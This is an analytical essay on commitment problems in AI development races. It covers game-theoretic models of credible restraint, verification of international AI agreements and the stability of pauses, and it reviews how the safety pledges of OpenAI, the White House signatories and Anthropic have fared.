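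B should therefore learn little from A's ten good years, since a hostile A might well have kept its promises too. Promises that A kept when it could have gained a lot by breaking them are much better evidence.

A developer's record is also less useful if its aims are likely to change. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change from one dispute to the next, the state doesn't acquire a reputation that affects later challengers. But some chance of change encourages a state to build a reputation while it can, for use when it is less willing to fight. Her model is about reputations for toughness, but the first result should also apply to reputations for restraint.

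### A model of promised restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and B is afraid of what A will do with it. The game has three stages:

1. A, which knows its own type, chooses a signal of size *m*. A benign A would gain nothing by dominating B, while a hostile A would gain *V*_D.
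2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B hasn't attacked, A gets its advantage and decides whether to dominate B. If it does, B loses *V*_B, which is more than *c*. Otherwise both get 0.

Suppose *c* is 10, *V*_D is 30, and the signal is a sunk cost, which A pays whatever it does later. A benign A would pay up to 10 to avoid being attacked. A hostile A would pay up to 40, because a successful signal saves it from a war that would cost 10 and lets it gain 30. A hostile A would therefore pay any amount that a benign A would, so B learns nothing from seeing A pay it. This is true whenever *V*_D is positive. Costs that A pays later fail for the same reason if A pays them regardless of its conduct.

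Now suppose that *m* is a penalty that A incurs only if it dominates B. A hostile A gets *V*_D − *m* by dominating B and 0 by refraining, so it refrains if *m* is at least *V*_D, which is 30 here. Both types will accept such a penalty, a benign A because it never expects to incur it, and a hostile A because it prefers peace, worth 0, to war, worth −10.

Like the contract that fined a developer for racing, the penalty makes A's intentions irrelevant instead of revealing them. A slightly smaller penalty would achieve nothing in this model. Both types of A would still accept a penalty of 25, but a hostile A would later dominate B, incur the penalty and still come out 5 ahead.

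Patell and Guest describe one case in which accepting a penalty does reveal A's type. A hostile A may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, B will catch up and threaten it. If it fears this more than a war now, and the penalty is at least *V*_D + *c*, or 40 in the example, it will refuse the penalty and fight, so only a benign A accepts. The case requires a government that would rather be attacked than give up the chance of domination, and such a government is presumably rare.

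Their main result also requires B to attack any A that refuses the penalty. A benign government might refuse because it fears being penalized by mistake, so B would be wrong to treat refusal as proof of hostility.

### Why a costly first step can still work for Kydd

Patell and Guest's result about sunk costs is compatible with Kydd's, in which benign players can reveal themselves with a costly first step. A sunk cost hurts benign and hostile players equally, whereas Kydd's first step hurts hostile players more. The step reveals a player's type only if that harm outweighs what a hostile player hopes to gain by being trusted later.

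In the reassurance game, exploiting a trusting rival in the second round was worth 2 to a hostile player. If it is worth *V* instead, and trust is *t*, the stakes of the first round must be at least *tV* to stop a hostile player from pretending to be benign. When trust is below 1/2, the most that a benign player will risk is still 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Some first step can therefore satisfy both conditions only if

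*V* ≤ 2 / (1 − 2*t*).

At a trust of 0.2, this limit is about 3.3. If the final prize is worth more than that to a hostile player, any step large enough to expose that player is too large for a benign player to risk. At a trust of 1/2 or more, a benign player will accept a first step of any size, but the step must still grow in proportion to the prize. If the prize is 30 and trust is 1/2, the players must play the first round for 15 times the ordinary stakes.

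### How much reassurance a rival needs

B doesn't need to be certain of A's restraint. Let *V*_B be 100 and *c* be 10, and let *q* be the probability that A will dominate B if B waits. Waiting costs B an average of 100*q*, and attacking costs it 10, so B holds off as long as *q* is at most 10%. In general, the condition is

*q* ≤ *c* / *V*_B.

If B is sure that A will get its advantage and that no penalty restrains it, B therefore needs 90% trust. Patell and Guest stress that a real adversary would be much less sure. It might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it for domination. Suppose B puts these three probabilities at 50%, 60% and 40%. Multiplying them gives 12%, so B attacks. If A can lower the last one to 30%, the product falls to 9% and B holds off. A has prevented a war even though B still thinks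 there is nearly a one in three chance that A would abuse its power. (These probabilities are invented.)

A more destructive war also makes B more willing to wait. If *c* were 50, as it might be with a nuclear-armed opponent, B would wait even if it thought the chance of domination was 50%. The formula also assumes that an attack always stops A. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping A, B would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 20%. If B expects to catch up in five years, A's restraint only has to last that long.

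These quantities explain much of the disagreement about whether AI will cause a war. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. Patell and Guest cite others who think such a war is unlikely, and themselves consider it quite unclear whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, since that state would have to be almost safe from retaliation.

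Companies cannot lawfully attack each other, so this part of the model applies to them only by analogy. A company that fears domination can leave a joint pause, go to court or ask its government to step in, all of which would harm it much less than a war. If leaving the pause would protect a company just as well as an attack and reduce its payoff by only 1, it would leave once the chance of domination exceeded 1%. Having less harmful options makes war less likely but can make cooperation more fragile.

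### When the developer's aims change

Patell and Guest give two reasons a promise that is credible today may not be later. The *power shift* problem is that a penalty that looks huge now may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The *type shift* problem is that A's aims may change. New leaders may replace those who made the promise, or the same leaders may grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No government has ever held this much power, so B cannot judge from experience how one would behave.

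An appendix covers the case where a benign A might become hostile before it gets its advantage. In that case, B will hold off only if the probability of A becoming hostile is at most *c*/*V*_B, which is 10% in the example.

That conclusion is too pessimistic if an adequate penalty is already in place. An A that has recently become hostile faces the same penalty as one that was always hostile. If it would gain 30 by dominating B and the penalty is 30, it still refrains. Drift matters only if the changed A's gain from domination exceeds *m*. Patell and Guest hint at this when they say the old costs may no longer be large enough, but in their formula every change towards hostility counts as dangerous.

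B should therefore ask how likely A's gain is to exceed the penalty when the time comes. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A's future leaders will gain nothing from domination, a 32% chance that they will gain 30 and an 8% chance that they will gain 200. Without a penalty, the chance of domination is 40%. A penalty of 30 reduces it to 8%, which is low enough for B to hold off, even though the penalty wouldn't stop leaders who would gain 200.

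Without an adequate penalty, B has to add the risk that A's aims will change to its doubts about A's present aims. If B is 95% sure that A is benign now, and thinks a benign A has a 6% chance of becoming hostile, the total risk is 5% + 0.95 × 6% = 10.7%. B would have accepted either risk alone, but not the two combined.

### Devices that make a promise binding

The simplest penalty for breaking a promise, a damaged reputation, is probably far too small to prevent domination. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments would have little power to punish a state that no longer needed them. The United States might still lose something by ruling other countries through fear when it could have prospered alongside them, but this loss alone is unlikely to be enough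 to deter it.

Laws could make using force politically harder by giving Congress more say over it. But they would have to cover new kinds of attack. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about wars, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A sudden attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Strengthening such laws could also alarm adversaries by suggesting that the United States expected to have these weapons soon.

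Patell and Guest therefore explore more speculative devices, which they say lie far outside normal security policy. The first is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that A loses if it breaks its promise. In principle, A could hand over as much as the promise requires. But if A gets its property back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. An aggressive A might also take the property back by force. The third party could reduce that danger by destroying the property as soon as A attacked B, so that A would have to attack B and the third party at once.

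Chips held abroad could avoid the problem of the fixed date. A, here the United States, could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet indefinitely. If A attacked B, the host country could seize or destroy them. Chips may also work better than money as power shifts. A sum worth 30 today might mean little to a state that AI had made enormously rich, while chips that A's advantage depends on become more valuable as that advantage grows. But A could move its most important work to chips at home before breaking its promise, so it would have to keep a large share of its computing power abroad, which few governments would accept.

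Another device would limit A's weapons instead of punishing their use. *Active shields*, which Patell and Guest take from Eric Drexler's 1987 writing, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of A's arsenal, since A could otherwise attack with the rest. A might also fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and B might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself in B's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location. But A couldn't use it to retaliate against B, so A would give up part of its deterrent.

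AI systems could have similar limits if developers trained them to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help with attacks. This would be a useful signal, but developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a full copy of a system can often remove its refusals cheaply. A could also use a system with these limits to invent weapons that work without it, or to build a successor that doesn't refuse.

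The last device is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut the power to A's main military data centres if sensors detected that A had struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a less drastic version. If any participant reported serious non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so nobody had to win a vote to impose them.

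An automatic penalty needs to be large to deter a hostile A, but a large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the penalty is 30 and a benign A thinks there is a 5% chance of a false alarm, it loses an average of 1.5 by agreeing to the penalty, much less than the 10 it would lose in a war. If it thinks the chance is above one third, it would rather fight. B could also fake evidence of an attack to switch off A's data centres.

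All these devices require B to check that they are in place and that A has no weapons or AI systems without them. Patell and Guest think several weaker measures together might be enough if B is uncertain about A's capabilities and intentions. If B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to dominate, they think a credible promise would require both great political effort and technical breakthroughs.

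### Promising to give away the winnings

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Companies that adopt it make a binding promise to give part of their prize to good causes if they win an AI race. The losers may receive none of this money, but in the model by Bova and colleagues they still benefit because they would rather see it go to good causes than to their rival.

Whether companies would join depends on what they think of the causes. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, so that without a clause its safety and expected payoff are both 0.2. Suppose too that both companies consider giving away the entire prize half as bad as a disaster. The smallest pledge that makes the leader completely safe is then 89% of the prize. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.56 even though it gives away most of its winnings, because it no longer has an 80% chance of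 causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing.

Bova and colleagues find that companies are usually more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company is bound alone. They call it a highly credible policy, but their evidence for this covers only the period before anyone wins. In their model, companies that sign before they know who is ahead would generally not want to abandon the clause when they find out.

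After winning, the leader in the example could refuse to pay and keep the whole prize, getting 1 instead of 0.56. To deter this, a penalty has to be worth at least 0.44 to the leader. The same condition applied to a hostile state, except that the state gained from domination rather than from an unpaid donation. A court can impose such a penalty on an ordinary company, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A company that valued the good causes as highly as its own profits would pay without any penalty, but only as long as its owners and directors felt the same way.

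### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offer an answer that doesn't depend on A's promises. They argue that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so it has reason not to try. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. In Patell and Guest's game, this corresponds to B using the second stage to stop A from reaching the third.

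The threat of sabotage has an important advantage over a promise because B acts while it still has the power to do so. In Fearon's terms, B has something to bargain with only until the balance shifts. It also doesn't matter how A's aims might change later if A never gets a decisive advantage.

B's beliefs about A still matter, however, because they determine whether B will carry out its threat. If *V*_B is 100 and B would lose 10 by sabotaging A's project, B will act only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If B can use an equally effective covert cyberattack and lose only 2, it will act once the chance is above 2%. Smaller losses from sabotage make the threat more believable but expose many harmless projects to attack, even one that B is 97% sure is harmless. A benign A would then have to reassure B after all, or go without AI systems it wanted for medicine or business.

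B also has to reassure A, because a threat works only if A believes that B will leave it alone when it holds back. Patell and Guest take this point from the economist Thomas Schelling. If A expects sabotage whatever it does, it has no reason to stop and good reason to hide or defend its data centres. B's promise not to sabotage ordinary AI development is therefore also a commitment problem.

Sabotage could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might attack data centres because it thought it could keep the conflict limited. A non-nuclear attack may seem safer than a nuclear one, and so more tempting. If the state misjudged its opponent's response, both could end up in the large war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

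Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence in 2025, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a state can do to earn trust. Judging by the numbers in their model, deterrence and earning trust can support each other. If sabotaging A's project costs B 10, B no longer has a reason to do it once A's restraint lowers the chance of domination from 12% to 9%. But if B can use a cyberattack that costs only 2, A has to lower the chance below 2% before its project is safe from sabotage.

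## Verification when inspection exposes secrets

Every penalty for breaking a promise depends on someone noticing the breach. If inspectors are good enough at this, a developer no longer has to judge its rival's intentions, because even a hostile rival has more to lose than to gain by cheating. But inspectors who can find a breach may also find secrets that help one side attack or outcompete the other.

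### The inspection condition

Suppose developers A and B have agreed to pause, and B would gain *g* by secretly training a new system. Inspectors would discover this with probability *p*, and B would then lose *L* through fines, sanctions or A's return to racing. B has no reason to cheat if

*pL* ≥ *g*.

If *g* is 2 and *L* is 10, inspectors need only a 20% chance of catching B to deter it. If *g* is 20 and *L* is still 10, even certain detection would not deter B, so A still needs some idea of how much B could gain.

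Inspectors can also accuse an honest developer. If they do so with probability *f*, honesty costs B an average of *fL*, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ *g*.

If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers, B's expected penalty is 4.5 higher when it cheats than when it is honest. That difference is more than enough to deter cheating, but an honest B still loses 0.5 on average. If only one developer in 20 cheats, about two thirds of all accusations are false. Punishing only developers who also fail a second, independent inspection would cut an honest developer's average loss to 0.025. Inspectors would catch only 25% of cheats both times, but a cheat would still lose about 2.5 on average. The second inspection helps much less if the same harmless peculiarity causes both false alarms.

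### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit arms because letting inspectors go anywhere would often make a state easier to attack. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by granting such access. Inspectors must learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

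In their model, A monitors B, which can try to arm in secret. The following numbers are invented, but the results come from their formulas. Everything the two states will ever divide is worth 10 today. A war or arms race would leave A with 4 and B with 3, and waste the other 3. Each attempt to arm costs B 0.1 and has a 30% chance of success, which would raise B's prospects to 8.5. B values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. A can reward B for complying with at most the 3 that conflict would waste, and withdraws the reward if it learns that B has cheated. A always learns of a successful attempt, and notices an unsuccessful one with probability τ. B complies if

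0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 3 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (8.5 − 3) − 0.1.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The condition holds when τ is at least 30%.

Now suppose A's spies alone would notice 10% of attempts. Inspectors can notice more, but each extra 10 percentage points of detection also reveals secrets that would help A in a war against B.

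| A's gain in a war from each extra 10 points | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 47% |

In the last row, no level of inspection works. The detection needed rises because inspection weakens B, which then has more to gain from arming. Inspection also has an upper limit, because A could attack while B is open to inspection, and B could expel the inspectors and arm. Beyond that limit, no division of the 10 prevents both. However, Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors reveal nothing useful in a war, an agreement is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

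Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off between transparency and security to explain why Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had helped to hide the programmes and also protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, but it was weak evidence, since Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he was innocent. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is harder to accept, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam may have wanted more than disarmament.

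Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Building a battleship took years in an open shipyard, so rivals could verify the limits through spies and newspapers, without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly to hide how small its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

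In principle, an independent inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. Narrower inspections can also protect secrets. Under the INF Treaty, a sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

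Companies face this trade-off too, because an inspection could expose their trade secrets. Courts can punish an auditor who passes one company's secrets to another, so companies should find it easier than hostile states do to agree on an independent inspector. But a competitor that obtained a copy of a company's best AI system would gain far more than most industrial spies do, and a lawsuit could not undo the leak.

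### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

How much inspectors need to see, and what else they see in the process, depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by *distinguishability*, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and *integration*, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is in use everywhere.

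| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: spying or limited inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953: worst prospects |

It is hard to tell whether nuclear technology is for military use because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear sites are separate from most other activities, so inspectors learn little about a country's army or economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but didn't mention any wider military risk.

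Biotechnology was once similarly isolated, but Vaynman and Volpe move it to the worst category from 1953, as molecular biology spread through medicine and industry. Countries still agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, though the agreement had serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe count those problems as support for their theory. Counting a weak treaty as support makes the theory hard to refute, since a failed negotiation would also confirm it.

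Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the superpowers' ability to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe argue instead that the rockets had changed. Military rockets had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood at well-known launch sites. Both explanations may be right, because these differences would help only if satellites were good enough to detect them.

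AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall into the worst category. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and states will be reluctant to reveal code that many of their other systems also use. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead, although a violation would then be discovered only after it had done harm.

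Their prediction is less convincing for limits on training the largest models. Training them requires thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and use a great deal of electricity. In that respect, a large data centre resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than a piece of software. But data centres also run software for hospitals and banks, so they are much less isolated than nuclear sites. AI's place in the table therefore depends on what the agreement limits and on whether inspectors can measure what chips do without seeing customers' data.

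### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", because researchers need them to develop vaccines and test defences. It does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

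In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and because livestock do carry anthrax, foreign experts argued about the cause for years. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that seemed far too large for defensive research, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

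Because the convention allowed defensive work, a state could always explain a suspicious laboratory as defensive. Some Soviet scientists believed that the United States was also hiding a weapons programme behind defensive research. Without inspections, exposure depended on accidents and defectors, and the penalty was too small or too uncertain to deter Soviet leaders. The experts' best clue in 1991 was the size of the equipment. A smaller programme would have been harder to identify, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

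### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an ideal agreement might approve a system only after its developer makes a good case that it is safe. AI safety is not yet understood well enough for this, so the report uses the amount of computation in a model's initial training as a proxy for danger.

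*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification. Some work inside AI chips, some use separate equipment and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If six independent layers each had only a 20% chance of detecting a breach, together they would have a 74% chance. But if each layer also wrongly accused 2% of honest developers, about 11% of honest developers would face at least one false accusation.

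Inspection methods work best in data centres that a country has declared, where inspectors can already count the chips. To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors could measure electricity use, record traffic between the chips or repeat part of a calculation to check it against what the developer reported. Suppose a developer hides forbidden work in 2% of the segments of an approved training run. If inspectors repeat 100 segments chosen at random, they have an 87% chance of including at least one falsified segment. Rounding differences can make an honest calculation come out slightly differently the second time, so inspectors need to distinguish these from cheating. They also need the developer's data and model, which are among the secrets it most wants to protect.

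None of this works on undeclared chips. A rival would have to find those through sales records, signs of unusual electricity use, spies and whistleblowers. A country could also declare a data centre for something like weather forecasting and train AI there, which is why Baker and colleagues include methods for verifying work unrelated to AI.

Verifying what a model can do is harder still. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had stayed below a computing limit or run a safety test, and still not know whether the model was safe. A computing limit also becomes less protective as researchers learn to build more powerful systems with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines limits on the research itself.

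Many of the tools do not exist yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for research on tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy, and for exercises in which people try to defeat a verification system. The following year, Baker and colleagues still devoted a chapter to open problems. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford published another long report that year, *Verification for International AI Governance*.

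Even a finished chip design would take time to spread. If every new chip had a built-in monitor from today, and total computing power doubled every six months, monitored chips would provide three quarters of it after a year. But all of today's chips would remain unmonitored, and they could still train models as large as today's.

Governments that wait for a political opening before starting work on these tools may therefore miss it. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Such openings may close long before engineers can design, test and install new hardware.

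### How long a verified pause can last

Verification that is adequate at the start of a pause may not remain so. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. Both stop improving their systems but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower could secretly resume research, so the leader needs to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

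A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. This is twice its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these to borrow as it closes the gap. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times as much computing power and needs 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7, so the leader has less than half as much time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' systems hasn't changed.

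The leader needs enough monitoring to deter cheating within that time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes racing and the cheat gets 1.0. Successful cheating is therefore worth an extra 0.7, and getting caught costs a cheat 2.2. By the inspection condition, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is

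1 − exp(−*mw*),

which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383.

Both countries must also prefer a monitored pause to racing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the pause is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than racing.

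| Age of pause (months) | Follower's catch-up time (months) | *m* needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring (racing gives 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The date depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
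| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months is left for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

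Gan's work partly tests a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years. Under the basic assumptions, the agreement would fail before the end of the second year. New chips shorten the response time, so in this model it would stop shrinking if the supply of computing power were frozen as well. That freeze would also deprive businesses and customers of chips they want for harmless purposes.

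Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping it. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be about 0.19, and each country would lose 5.2 as a result, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A country might cheat anyway because it values victory more than its rival realises, so the leader still has reason to care about the follower's intentions.

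Gan's model leaves out false accusations, which would make the pause fail sooner. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest country during the response period, and that an accusation restarts the race. The pause is then worth slightly less to both countries, so a cheat has slightly less to lose. The time inspectors need rises from 6.9 to 8.2 months, and the pause fails after about 13 months instead of 19. The model also leaves out the loss of secrets, since the 27*m* covers only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspectors exposed valuable secrets too, countries would accept even less monitoring.

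The payoffs are guesses, and Gan says no evidence guides the most important ones. They also imply much less danger than Gan's simulation of AI development, in which racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the pause holds only between about month 6 and month 10. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible, but by month 10 the follower can catch up too quickly for affordable monitoring to deter it.

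The model also assumes that a follower that cheats gains something important as soon as it overtakes the leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start does overtake the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The clock therefore matters most if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example by attacking its rival's data centres.

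## How AI developers' promises have held up

AI companies have been promising restraint since at least 2018, and by late 2026 competition had made several of their promises harder to keep. To judge such a promise, a rival needs to know what the company gave up by making it, whether a hostile or merely commercial developer would have made it too, and what the company did once keeping it required a large sacrifice. Most of the promises required little sacrifice to make, so how companies treated them later is usually better evidence than the fact that they made them.

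### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

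Stepping aside would remove the pressure that drives the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, a laggard with an enmity of 0.25 gets 0.75 if it steps aside and the leader stays completely safe. Breaking its promise and overtaking could get it almost 0.8, a gain of only about 0.05, so a small penalty would be enough to deter it. A laggard with an enmity of 1 would gain almost 0.8 by breaking the same promise. The pledge is therefore most believable when the company wouldn't much mind the other project succeeding. OpenAI limited its pledge to projects of that kind, but OpenAI itself would decide which ones qualified.

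OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the pledge, since any sacrifice lay years ahead, and a hostile company could have made it just as easily. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the pledge alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI said would keep it from chasing unlimited profit at the risk of catastrophe. The cap was better evidence of restraint because it reduced what investors could gain if the company won. But it could last only as long as the corporate structure behind it, and OpenAI later restructured itself into a for-profit company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in the process.

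In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer keep its promise to step aside for a safer rival, although the charter containing that promise was still on its website in June. Chief executive Sam Altman had also written in April that AGI works like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring.

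Altman's argument has some force. If five companies are close to AGI and one steps aside to help another, the one it helps still has three rivals. But a company with products to sell would want to share the technology broadly anyway. OpenAI never stepped aside for anyone, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn the public's trust. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

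When so many companies sign, a signature is weak evidence of any one company's intentions. If A thinks a company is 60% likely to be benign, and expects all benign companies and 95% of hostile ones to sign, the company's signature raises that probability to just 61%.

The July commitments also applied only to AI models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover. Yet in the game-theoretic models of a race, the company that is behind often has the most to gain by cutting precautions. The White House changed the wording of this limit when the other eight companies signed.

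Outsiders who score compliance must rely largely on what companies disclose. In a hypothetical example, 80% of companies protect their models properly, but only a quarter of those publish how they do it, because the details would help thieves. Only 20% of companies then get credit for security, although three quarters of the rest also protect their models properly. A low score can therefore reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Companies may also score well for safety reports they would have published anyway to attract customers.

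### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which was a little softer. In it, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

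This promise committed Anthropic to holding back even if rivals raced. When a rival races, a benign developer in a stag hunt gets −1 for holding back and 0 for racing, so it would regret keeping such a promise. The promise makes sense only if the danger is extreme. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state pauses while an equally capable rival races only if losing control would be more than 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If losing control would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the state pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too.

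On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (Firstpost) reports that the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, Anthropic had moved from the top range to the middle one, either because it now thought the danger was smaller or because it had never wanted to pause alone regardless of the consequences.

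Anthropic (2026) said in its post on the change that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version requires the company to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and sets rules for outside review of those reports. These duties are easier to keep than a promise to pause, and easier for outsiders to check. They also cost much less, so a company interested only in profit would be more willing to accept them.

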